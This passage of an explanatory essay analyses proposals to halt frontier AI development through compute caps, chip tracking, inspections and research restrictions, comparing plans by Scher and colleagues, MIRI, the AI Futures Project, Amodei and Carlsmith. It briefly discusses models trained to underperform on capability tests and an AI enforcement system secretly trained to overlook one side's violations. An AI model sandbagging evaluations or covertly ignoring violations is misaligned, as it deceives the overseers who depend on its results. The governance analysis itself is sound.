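A technical body under a Director-General would propose changes to the limits, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve them unanimously. In urgent cases, the Director-General alone could change the training limits or how large a cluster people may keep unmonitored, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

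This arrangement allows a quick response to a sudden discovery. It works less well against a steady fall in costs, because either government could block a lower cap by doing nothing, and an unchanged cap becomes looser every year. If the cap instead fell on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to stop it, a deadlock would leave the halt as strict as before. But both governments would first have to accept the schedule, knowing that it might turn out too strict.

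The technical body would see every legal run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and could test the resulting models, so it would notice if the same amount of compute began to produce better ones. But it would learn nothing this way about a secret project with better methods.

### Finding the chips

To enforce a cap on training runs, authorities need to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues propose giving each country 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and either move it to a declared facility or set up monitoring on site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified that they had been destroyed.

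The methods for finding clusters depend on their size. An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city. Satellites can see the power lines, the substations and the waste heat. For smaller sites, authorities would go through the sales records of chip makers and server companies, interview technicians, reward informants and set up false sales to catch smugglers. Scher and colleagues give rough dates by which they expect to register clusters of each size:

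| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

With today's training methods, the authorities would find clusters of most sizes at about the time those clusters could complete a prohibited run. If the agreement began after the computation needed for training had fallen another tenfold, 100 chips could train an equally capable model in 12 days, but finding them would still take about 100 days. The expected dates also conflict with the draft's 120-day deadline, since the authorities would not find clusters of just over sixteen chips until the second year. MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably.

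Smuggled chips are a bigger gap than small legal clusters. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, with few official records for tracing them. Peter Barnett stresses that the number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share of the total. If authorities located 99% of 50 million chips, the remaining 500,000 could train several frontier models at once.

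### Watching new production and use

New chips are much easier to track than old ones. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for them. Two or three firms dominate production of the specialized memory these chips use. China is building its own supply chain, which is still small but would need monitoring too. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

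The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. A country could join the agreement, build factories with imported machines, then leave and still produce chips for many years. Finished chips lose their value sooner. The council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no member builds up a large surplus.

Inspectors would then have to tell permitted work from prohibited training. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. As long as that remains true, slower cables would allow chips to serve customers but not to train a large model. Scher and colleagues propose switching off the chips wherever inspectors couldn't be sure that the work was permitted.

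Chips that report their own use would make much of this less intrusive, but they aren't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for designs that could withstand a competent government, and hope that engineers could adapt existing chips within another one or two years. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site.

### When the limits reach ordinary computers

Barnett describes two stages in which falling costs affect the scheme. At first, training a dangerous model still requires a large monitored cluster, but the compute needed drops below the legal limit. Governments can respond by lowering the limit, since they know where the chips are. Later, the compute needed drops so far that a dangerous model can be trained on a cluster smaller than those governments monitor. Lowering the training limit no longer helps, because nobody can enforce it on unmonitored clusters,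 and the only remedy left is to monitor smaller clusters.

Shrinking the permitted cluster gains little time. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to drop from sixteen H100-equivalents to eight. Halving the cluster delays its owner by ln 2 / ln *r* years, where *r* is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. That is under four months if *r* is ten and about seven and a half months if *r* is three. Cutting the limit from sixteen chips to one gains 1.2 years if *r* is ten and 2.5 years if *r* is three. But a one-chip limit would also require finding every H100, which Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone to manage.

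As training takes less compute, ordinary computers eventually become enough to train a dangerous model. The table shows when someone could do so in a year on sixteen H100s or on one gaming card, depending on how much compute the model would take with today's methods. It assumes that the gaming card has a tenth of an H100's speed and that utilisation is 40% in both cases.

| Compute a dangerous model takes today (FLOP) | 16 H100s, at 3× a year | 16 H100s, at 10× a year | Gaming card, at 3× a year | Gaming card, at 10× a year |
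|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 8.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 7.7 years | 3.7 years | 12 years | 5.9 years |
| 10<sup>29</sup> | 12 years | 5.7 years | 17 years | 7.9 years |

If a halt slowed the yearly fall in costs from tenfold to about threefold, the 3× columns would apply. All the figures assume that costs can keep falling this far, which nobody has shown, and they don't consider whether a gaming card has enough memory for the job. The unknown in the first column matters as much as the rate, because each extra factor of 100 adds two years if costs fall tenfold a year and a little over four if they fall threefold.

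The limits would start to affect people with no interest in frontier AI long before a single card was enough. Scher and colleagues write that it is unclear whether governments could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable even if they could. Barnett adds that better methods for training a model across many small sites would make the problem arrive sooner, since each site might be legal on its own. Both treat limits on research as the way to avoid this outcome, so they don't expect a compute cap to hold by itself for decades.

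### Changes that governments could not undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI and judges how easily they could reverse each one. This table shows some of those that concern chips and compute.

| Development | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms | almost impossible |
| New kinds of AI that need far less compute | almost impossible |
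| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | almost impossible |
| AI chips spread too widely to track | difficult |
| Chip factories spread too widely to track | difficult |
| Owners learn to evade the monitoring of chips | yes |
| States refuse inspections | yes |

These are one researcher's judgements, but the order makes sense. People can't forget a published method, so a cap that has come down because of better algorithms can't safely go back up. Chips wear out, and governments can buy them back or seize them. A government that refuses inspectors this year may let them in after an election or an accident.

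The third row shows why the cap has to come early. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training no longer contain it, and authorities would have to monitor every cluster that could run a copy. Deleting the model wouldn't be enough, because its owner couldn't prove to a rival government that no copies remained. The largest open-weight models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

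Barnett doubts that anyone would recognise the point of no return in time, so he recommends modest precautions now. Governments could require new chips to report their location, and could encourage small customers to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips. They could do both without deciding on a halt. These measures would slow the spread of hardware but would not affect how fast methods improve.

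### Caps tied to measured capability

A regulator who can't predict how fast costs will fall could measure what models can do and adjust the rules accordingly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers several versions of this approach for American companies. It proposes slowing progress in the United States first and extending the rules to other countries later.

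Its main proposal is to set minimum shares of each company's compute for certain uses. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with access inside the company would check these shares and test its models, including unreleased ones, using a combined score such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. If capabilities rose too fast, the government would raise the minimum shares. Setting the share for outside customers at 100% would amount to a pause.

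The proposal handles falling costs better than a fixed limit on operations. If a new method made training ten times cheaper, the tests would reveal it and the government could tighten the shares, even if it had not known *r* in advance. An alternative is to let only some models do AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit the estimated risk of losing control for good to something like 1% a month, but admits that such estimates are subjective and that companies would pressure the people making them.

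But a model's capabilities are measured after it is trained, and the first model over a capability limit might be the one that can't be contained. For that reason MIRI, which would also prefer limits on capability, settles for counting the operations used in training. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability.

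The tests cover only companies that let auditors in, which is the bigger limitation for a lasting halt. They don't restrain a small group with sixteen chips or a foreign developer. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up if American ones stopped, longer than the four-to-eight-month gap between them, because they could no longer copy newer American models and methods. It concludes that rules in one country can gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. It also warns that such an agreement would need to deal with chips outside its reach.

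The two kinds of cap can complement each other. Each year, officials could test the best models that developers train legally at 10<sup>23</sup> or 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, work out how fast the compute requirement is falling, and lower the compute cap to match. Developers would still know before each run whether it was legal. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for such tests, although it leaves the decision to the council.

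### Cost, intrusion and states that refuse

The limit would place little burden on ordinary computing at first. Gaming consoles, phones and most company servers fall far below sixteen H100-equivalents, and data centres could go on running existing models for their customers. Universities would be affected more. Three standard servers with eight H100s each exceed the limit if they are in the same building, so a department that owned them would have to move them to a monitored site and use them over a network. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, because many researchers already rent computing that way. Their judgement is fair for a limit of sixteen chips, but the burden would grow each time falling costs forced the limit down.

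Scher and colleagues also address the objection that the scheme gives governments dangerous powers by centralising AI hardware and putting inspectors inside private facilities. They answer that governments already inspect nuclear plants and control exports, and that a company or state that built a superintelligence would gain far more power than any inspector. The comparison with nuclear plants works as long as the inspectors visit a few thousand large buildings. The argument about superintelligence will persuade only people who already expect one soon. Neither answer would justify watching home computers, and Scher and colleagues don't claim that it would.

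States that refuse inspection are a harder problem, particularly where the chips are on military sites. The draft allows up to twenty surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. Both countries would still have their spies and satellites. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites in the START treaties despite deep mistrust. But a missile silo is easy to recognise, whereas inspectors at a military data centre would have to find out what secret work the computers are doing.

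The main tool against countries outside the agreement is an embargo, in which members wouldn't sell them AI chips or the machines to make them. This is realistic because there are few manufacturers. But the embargo wouldn't affect the chips those countries already own, and each year they need fewer chips to reach the same AI capabilities.

The same applies to the argument that large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP currently takes about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, which no country could conceal. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, an equally capable model would need fewer than 10,000 chips after a year and a half and fewer than 100 after three and a half years. If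 it fell threefold a year, reaching those levels would take about three years and seven years.

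## Limits on research and on the spread of methods

Better methods make a compute cap less effective every year, so Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably take research restrictions. These are legal limits on research that would make AI more capable or make a halt harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a durable halt has to cover compute, algorithms and data, since advances in one can cancel out limits on another.

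A regulator who lowered the cap every year could keep up with steady progress, but Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate they use. An approach other than deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, might also need so little compute that no cap would prevent its use.

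### What governments would have to restrict

Limits on research would most obviously target new training methods, which are hard to define. In Miotti's 2023 treaty draft, algorithmic improvements include any advance in AI methods that makes advanced systems more capable or reduces the computing, data, time or cost of developing them. Read literally, this covers most machine-learning research.

Proposed research limits also cover methods for training a model across many small clusters. Typically, each site trains its own copy for a while, then the sites combine their changes over a fairly slow connection. Leading companies still publish research on these methods. Scher and colleagues would also restrict the hardware by monitoring any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount on sixteen H100s, even if its chips are slow. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory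 per parameter, so a site at that limit could hold a model of roughly 80 billion parameters. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for the traffic between sites, though a competent group might disguise it.

PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes limits on publishing algorithms that make models much more efficient to train or run. It suggests enforcing them the way governments enforce bans on illegal pornography. But a moderator can usually recognise a banned image on sight, whereas judging whether a new training method is dangerous takes an expert and perhaps an experiment.

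Releasing a model's trained parameters spreads the results of research even if nobody publishes the methods. Barnett thinks that if a developer shared a dangerous model with only a few people, authorities might be able to stop it from spreading further but would struggle to prove that they had. A separate rule against releasing the closed models that exist when a halt begins would be fairly easy to check, because few companies have them.

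Improvements in data are the hardest for limits on research to cover. In the experiment by Patel and his co-author, newer data saved more compute than newer training recipes did. Scher and colleagues count ways of selecting and generating data as AI methods, but a company that pays doctors to write practice problems isn't doing research in any ordinary sense, so a ban on research could leave much of this progress untouched.

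### Article VIII of the 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues set out their research restrictions in Article VIII of the draft agreement. It covers four kinds of work:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it
- methods for training on scattered hardware outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits
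- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The limits cover chip research partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

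A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and propose changes to them. These changes would need the same approval as changes to the training limits.

Members also couldn't fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply tools for it. These limits are meant to stop a company from splitting the work between countries, for example by hiring a researcher in one country to operate chips in another.

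If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has broader rules. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that makes models more capable or more efficient, as well as all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. The narrower wording in Article VIII would interfere less with ordinary research, but it leaves a gap for small improvements. A method that cuts training compute by a fifth is not dramatic, yet ten such methods together would cut it about ninefold. Most of the individual improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested cut compute by less than a factor of two. If the division judged each paper separately, it could approve many small improvements that add up to a year's worth of progress.

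### How inspectors would check

Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted research, explain the rules to them and punish violations. Researchers who made a prohibited discovery by accident could report it through a secure channel. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, possibly with an observer from the researcher's own country. The agreement would also allow officials to track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

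Inspectors could also find evidence in the legal training runs they monitor. If the code for a run contained a method that wasn't on the approved list, that would probably mean somebody had done restricted research.

Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation, and members would offer asylum to them and their families. Contracts that forbid employees to report violations would be void. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but note that governments might see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

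Little is known about how well these checks would work. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers how governments could verify restrictions but leaves open which research they should restrict, which must be decided before interviewers can ask useful questions.

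### How many people could advance the frontier

Scher and colleagues think the checks are feasible because few people can do the research. The table gives their estimates, along with the number of teams needed to interview everyone twice a year if each team holds two interviews a day, 200 days a year.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis | Interview teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | hundreds | common belief, and one laboratory head's guess of under 150 | 3, for 500 people |
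| Technical staff at top AI companies | about 5,000 | 2,708 names on six models' contributor lists, plus an allowance for other companies | 25 |
| People who attend leading AI conferences | about 70,000 | attendance estimates | 350 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions or tens of millions | course enrolments and 8 million users of a model-sharing site | 40,000, for 8 million people |

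Governments could easily interview the first two groups and, at some expense, the third. They couldn't realistically interview the fourth.

The estimate of a few hundred specialists probably wouldn't hold as training takes less compute. David Luan, who then ran an Amazon research laboratory, guessed that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with an enormous computing budget. That skill matters less when someone can match the best models from the time of the halt with sixteen chips. Andrej Karpathy built nanochat largely on his own, and the training rule Muon came out of a contest among volunteers. Barnett's count of past inventions also suggests that researchers can discover many methods on small machines. By the time sixteen chips are enough, the group worth watching could be closer in size to the 70,000 conference attendees than to a few hundred specialists.

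The number of experts might still shrink during a halt. Universities would stop teaching prohibited methods, companies would close their research teams, and people who moved to other work would gradually lose their skills. But these changes would take years, and the 2025 figure of 5,000 may already be too low. In the AI Futures Project's calculation, research staff had been doubling every year.

Researchers could also move abroad. MIRI warns that even a few top researchers could make a big difference to an AI programme outside the agreement. It proposes funding safer jobs for former AI developers, which would also make them more expensive to hire away. The International Science and Technology Center has paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research since 1994 for a similar reason. MIRI also proposes making researchers liable to arrest if they continue prohibited work abroad.

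### Earlier attempts to control knowledge

*Restricting Dangerous Research* looks for lessons for AI in past limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research. Scher and colleagues cite several of the same cases as precedents. Governments and scientists were willing to restrict knowledge in these cases, but the results were mixed.

**Nuclear weapons.** Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret in the United States from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. Secrecy didn't stop the Soviet Union, which had spies in the American programme and tested a bomb in 1949. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to secrets to design a bomb, and within three years they had a design that experts thought would work. By then, a competent group could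 design a bomb without the secrets, but to build one it still needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Secrecy probably delayed some countries and made their programmes more expensive, but controls on materials, treaties and political pressure did more to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

AI differs from nuclear weapons because its scarce material is computing power, and better methods reduce the amount needed. Published discoveries have not cut the plutonium needed for a bomb tenfold each year. Nuclear secrecy also began inside a wartime government project, whereas AI researchers have already published most of the basic methods.

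**Cryptography.** Until 1996, American export law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting messages, which soon spread abroad. Supporters later exported its code as printed books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned them. Because of the controls, American companies sold web browsers with weak encryption abroad for years. But the controls didn't contain the underlying ideas. British intelligence staff had secretly invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and American academics reinvented and published it within a few years.

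This precedent is discouraging for limits on AI methods, but the comparison is imperfect. Anyone with an ordinary computer can use an encryption method at full strength, whereas a new training method is of little use for building a frontier model without a lot of chips. The American rules also mainly restricted exports, so researchers could keep working at home and foreign companies could sell the same products. A global research ban wouldn't leave those gaps. Still, as training takes less compute, controlling AI methods becomes more like controlling cryptography and less like controlling nuclear weapons.

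**Biology.** In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety guidelines that still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. Regulators later relaxed the rules as the work came to look less risky. In January 2012, influenza researchers paused some bird flu experiments for about a year, though journals published the two studies that had prompted the pause. From 2014 to 2017, the American government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza and certain other viruses more dangerous.

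These pauses show that scientists will sometimes stop work they fear, and that controlling grants is an effective way to stop them. But each pause was narrow and lasted three years at most, and the scientists mostly wanted to find a safe way to resume. AI research depends much more on company money than on grants, and a halt might have to last for decades.

### Whether the restrictions could work

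Critics' most obvious argument comes from cryptography, where a method is a short text that nobody can recall once it is public. That is a good reason not to rely on recalling methods. Article VIII instead aims to prevent new discoveries, and the training cap is meant to be low enough to be safe with the methods people already know. Companies also keep useful methods secret for months or years, so ideas don't always spread at once. But a single leak could undo years of secrecy, and someone else could have the same idea even without a leak.

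Another objection is that useful and dangerous research overlap. A better way to train a model on proteins may also work for language. Training models on human ratings began partly as safety research and then helped to turn language models into popular products. The controlled category provides some flexibility, because researchers could continue ambiguous work while officials monitored it. The ban would still hold back a considerable amount of useful research, because officials who feared missing a breakthrough would probably restrict too much and researchers would avoid topics near the boundary. Scher and colleagues accept that the ban may have to be fairly broad within AI, though they hope it would hardly affect other fields.

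A state could also run a secret programme. Barnett points out that governments that won't let inspectors into military data centres may not let them into classified research either. Even an honest government would then struggle to prove that it had no programme. He thinks people would notice if a government recruited many of the top researchers, because there are few of them. In a similar case in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they might be building a bomb. A general ban on publishing would remove that clue, since everyone in the field would stop. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large project but concede that a few researchers with common hardware might escape attention.

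Limits on AI research raise concerns about both free speech and government power. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing and teaching AI methods would raise the same question for a much larger field. Leicht warns in *Locked Down* that government control of information about AI also concentrates power dangerously. Scher and colleagues reply that narrow rules and openness about their use would limit abuse. They suggest starting with limits on funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. These limits would be much less intrusive than tracking people, but they wouldn't stop anyone determined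 to continue.

If AI systems can do the research themselves, Barnett expects limits on human researchers to be far less effective. These systems need chips to run, though, and inspectors in large data centres could check what they are working on, much as companies already watch for customers who want help with biological weapons. But Scher and colleagues think it is much harder to verify that an existing model isn't doing prohibited research than to verify that nobody is training a new one. Inspectors also wouldn't see what people do with open-weight models on small private clusters. Scher and colleagues considered the problem manageable because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of speeding up progress towards superintelligence very much. Governments that begin a halt later can't assume the same about the models that exist by then.

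### Software around a model

In 2026, a critic who broadly supported moratoriums on data centres argued that they would not restrict a growing source of progress, improvements to the software around a finished model, such as its instructions, tools and automatic checks. Many of these improvements are text files or a few hundred lines of code. Early evidence suggested that giving AI agents written guides to a task raised their success rate by about 16 percentage points.

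Automatic checking shows how such gains arise. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and a program can reliably recognise a correct answer. After *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, two attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 75%. If it has a 1% chance on each attempt, it needs 69 attempts to reach 50%. More attempts don't help if the model can never do the task.

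Article VIII would do little about this. Its first category covers methods for training AI, and the draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. A government couldn't enforce a ban on better prompts without watching how ordinary people use computers.

The best reply is that these gains may be limited. The critic thought they might improve what a fixed model can do only two- or threefold. If a threefold improvement were worth three times the training compute, a small actor would match the stopped frontier just under six months sooner if costs fell tenfold a year, or a year sooner if they fell threefold. Some of the more ambitious ideas, such as large teams of cooperating agents, may also need better models than a halt would permit. But nobody has measured how large the gains could become, so regulators would have to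 test models with the best software available and set the training limits low enough to allow for later improvements.

### Slowing discovery without stopping it

Even imperfect research restrictions can be useful. If research stayed legal during a halt, the central guess is that the owner of sixteen H100s would wait 6.8 years to match Grok 4. If restrictions halved the remaining logarithmic rate of progress, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.8 a year and the wait would be about 14 years. If they removed nine-tenths of the remaining progress, the wait would be nearly 70 years, although no forecast is reliable that far ahead.

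Governments could also slow the riskiest work without banning it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds at which automated AI research would probably pose severe risks. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources to safer work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Governments would not need to classify every paper, but companies might continue the risky work anyway if they expected a large enough reward from it.

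The slowdown has to affect countries outside the agreement too. MIRI argues that a state with little computing power would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips. That is plausible if the state has to work alone. With 5,000 H100s, it could match Grok 4 in about eleven months if the compute needed kept falling tenfold a year. If nobody else published new methods and the state's own research cut the compute needed tenfold every ten years, it would take nine years. One leaked breakthrough that cut the compute needed eightfold would let the state match Grok 4 immediately.

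## How long a halt could last and what would follow it

Most people who want a halt don't expect it to be permanent. They want time, and they disagree about how much they need and what to do with it. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, yet Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group doesn't think people can prevent it forever.

A halt is usually meant to give safety research time to catch up. Carlsmith reasons that if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe, they will eventually build something they can't control. How useful the time is depends on which models exist when the halt starts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious extent. Researchers would have had little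 to study. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

The AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when AI systems are good enough to help with the safety work. But it admits that if companies can't protect their models, waiting gives competitors better models to steal or distil. A late halt would then make it cheaper for those competitors to catch up.

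### From an extra year to several decades

Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He isn't proposing a halt, since companies would go on training models. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do.
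2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's main worry about speed is that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which he says has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026. He also wants to preserve the American lead over China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. These would make it harder for a follower to catch up cheaply while the leaders slowed down.

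According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of three and a half to five months. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would gain an estimated two or three days, which Lifland thinks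 is slightly too low. If that is roughly right, pausing training gains very little time unless research also slows.

Lifland doesn't think a year or two would be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. He expects that to take many years, longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would have the United States pause AI research at once while it negotiated one. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

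AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor's *View* describes a pause of a couple of years in frontier development as part of this longer slowdown. Under the plan, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Both countries accept "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning that each can destroy the other's AI hardware if the deal collapses.

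Unlike the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the AI 2040 plan makes research public. Everyone, including people outside the deal, can then use each new saving, so the plan has to rely on controlling chips. In return, governments can see what each company is doing. Companies inside the deal also keep improving their models slowly, so an outsider who reached the old frontier would face defenders with better models. In a complete halt, the defenders' models would not have improved.

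Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades, so their draft restricts research as well as training and chips. But if the research restrictions only halved the remaining progress during a halt, the owner of sixteen H100s would still match Grok 4 in about 14 years. The restrictions would have to slow progress much more than that to delay such small clusters by several decades.

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing extremely dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, provided the limits got stricter over time. He doubts this would work for decades. He uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and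 a half. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the first developer would take one year and the second would take two. But if a halt slowed the fall to about threefold a year, Carlsmith's figures would be roughly right.

| Proposal | Time it aims to gain | What it assumes about progress or cost | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | a year or two | AI systems are speeding up progress | evaluators inside companies, agreed limits on pace, export controls |
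| Carlsmith | at least a few years | compute needed falls 2.8-fold a year, perhaps less in a halt | international limits on compute that tighten |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | about a decade | new methods are available to everyone | public research, verified limits, threat to destroy hardware |
| Scher and colleagues | decades | compute needed falls threefold a year | caps on training and clusters, research ban |

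### When more delay stops being worthwhile

A halt also does more harm the longer it lasts. People die of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and the world remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent. Carlsmith compares these losses with the benefit of waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He assumes a 0.1% risk each year of a disaster that would end civilisation and doesn't involve AI. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks completely, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

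Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He also discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which considers only people alive today and generally supports a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight, so he accepts longer delays. Under both approaches, waiting makes sense only while safety research keeps reducing the risk fast enough, so a long halt in which nobody learns much is hard to justify even if the initial danger is very high.

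Falling costs make it more likely each year that someone will secretly build AI more capable than any that existed when the halt began. Safety research would have to reduce the danger by enough to offset this added risk as well.

### Ways to end a halt safely

The most direct way out of a halt is to solve alignment. Researchers would learn how to build systems more capable than the halt allows without losing control of them, and governments would lift the limits. But alignment research requires capable models to study and a lot of computing, so a strict halt can hinder it. Carlsmith expects human researchers to be too few and too slow if the problem is hard, and wants existing AI systems to do much of the work. Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether a year or two would help enough, and nobody has a reliable way to settle this in advance. Amodei also asserts that people can build AI safely,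 but Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't argue for this enough.

Trusted AI systems could extend a halt by helping to enforce it. They might analyse chip records from thousands of sites, or check a company's evidence without revealing its secrets to a foreign inspector. They wouldn't need to be superintelligent, but rival governments would each have to trust them. If one side had secretly trained a model to overlook that side's violations, using it would be worse than using none. This approach therefore requires at least a partial solution to alignment and a good way to show others that it works. Systems for narrow jobs such as checking chip records could come years before any that governments would trust to run the whole scheme.

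Better defences would make it less dangerous for weaker actors to catch up. Fist and colleagues recommend faster development of technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI, whether or not governments slow AI down. A halt would give defenders one advantage, because the most capable models that outsiders could match already exist. A software company can use those models to attack its own products and fix the flaws they find. But GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that fixes would have to reach users much faster than they do now.

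Defences against biological weapons will probably take longer, because they depend on physical equipment and on medicines that people have to test. Carlsmith warns that the danger from biology may grow faster than the defences. All this work would have to be finished before small groups reach the level of capability at which the halt stopped development, which could happen within a few years if research continues. Defences built for the abilities of existing models might also fail if a developer builds a more capable one.

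Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose using the halt to make human researchers more intelligent, who would then work on alignment. They doubt that even today's most brilliant researchers are clever enough to solve it. The book's website calls for a crash programme to enhance adults, which would avoid waiting twenty years for a generation of children to grow up.

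Scientists would first have to discover how to enhance people, then enhance enough of them, and then wait while they did the research at the speed of a biological brain. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. The enhanced people might also use their abilities to seek power.

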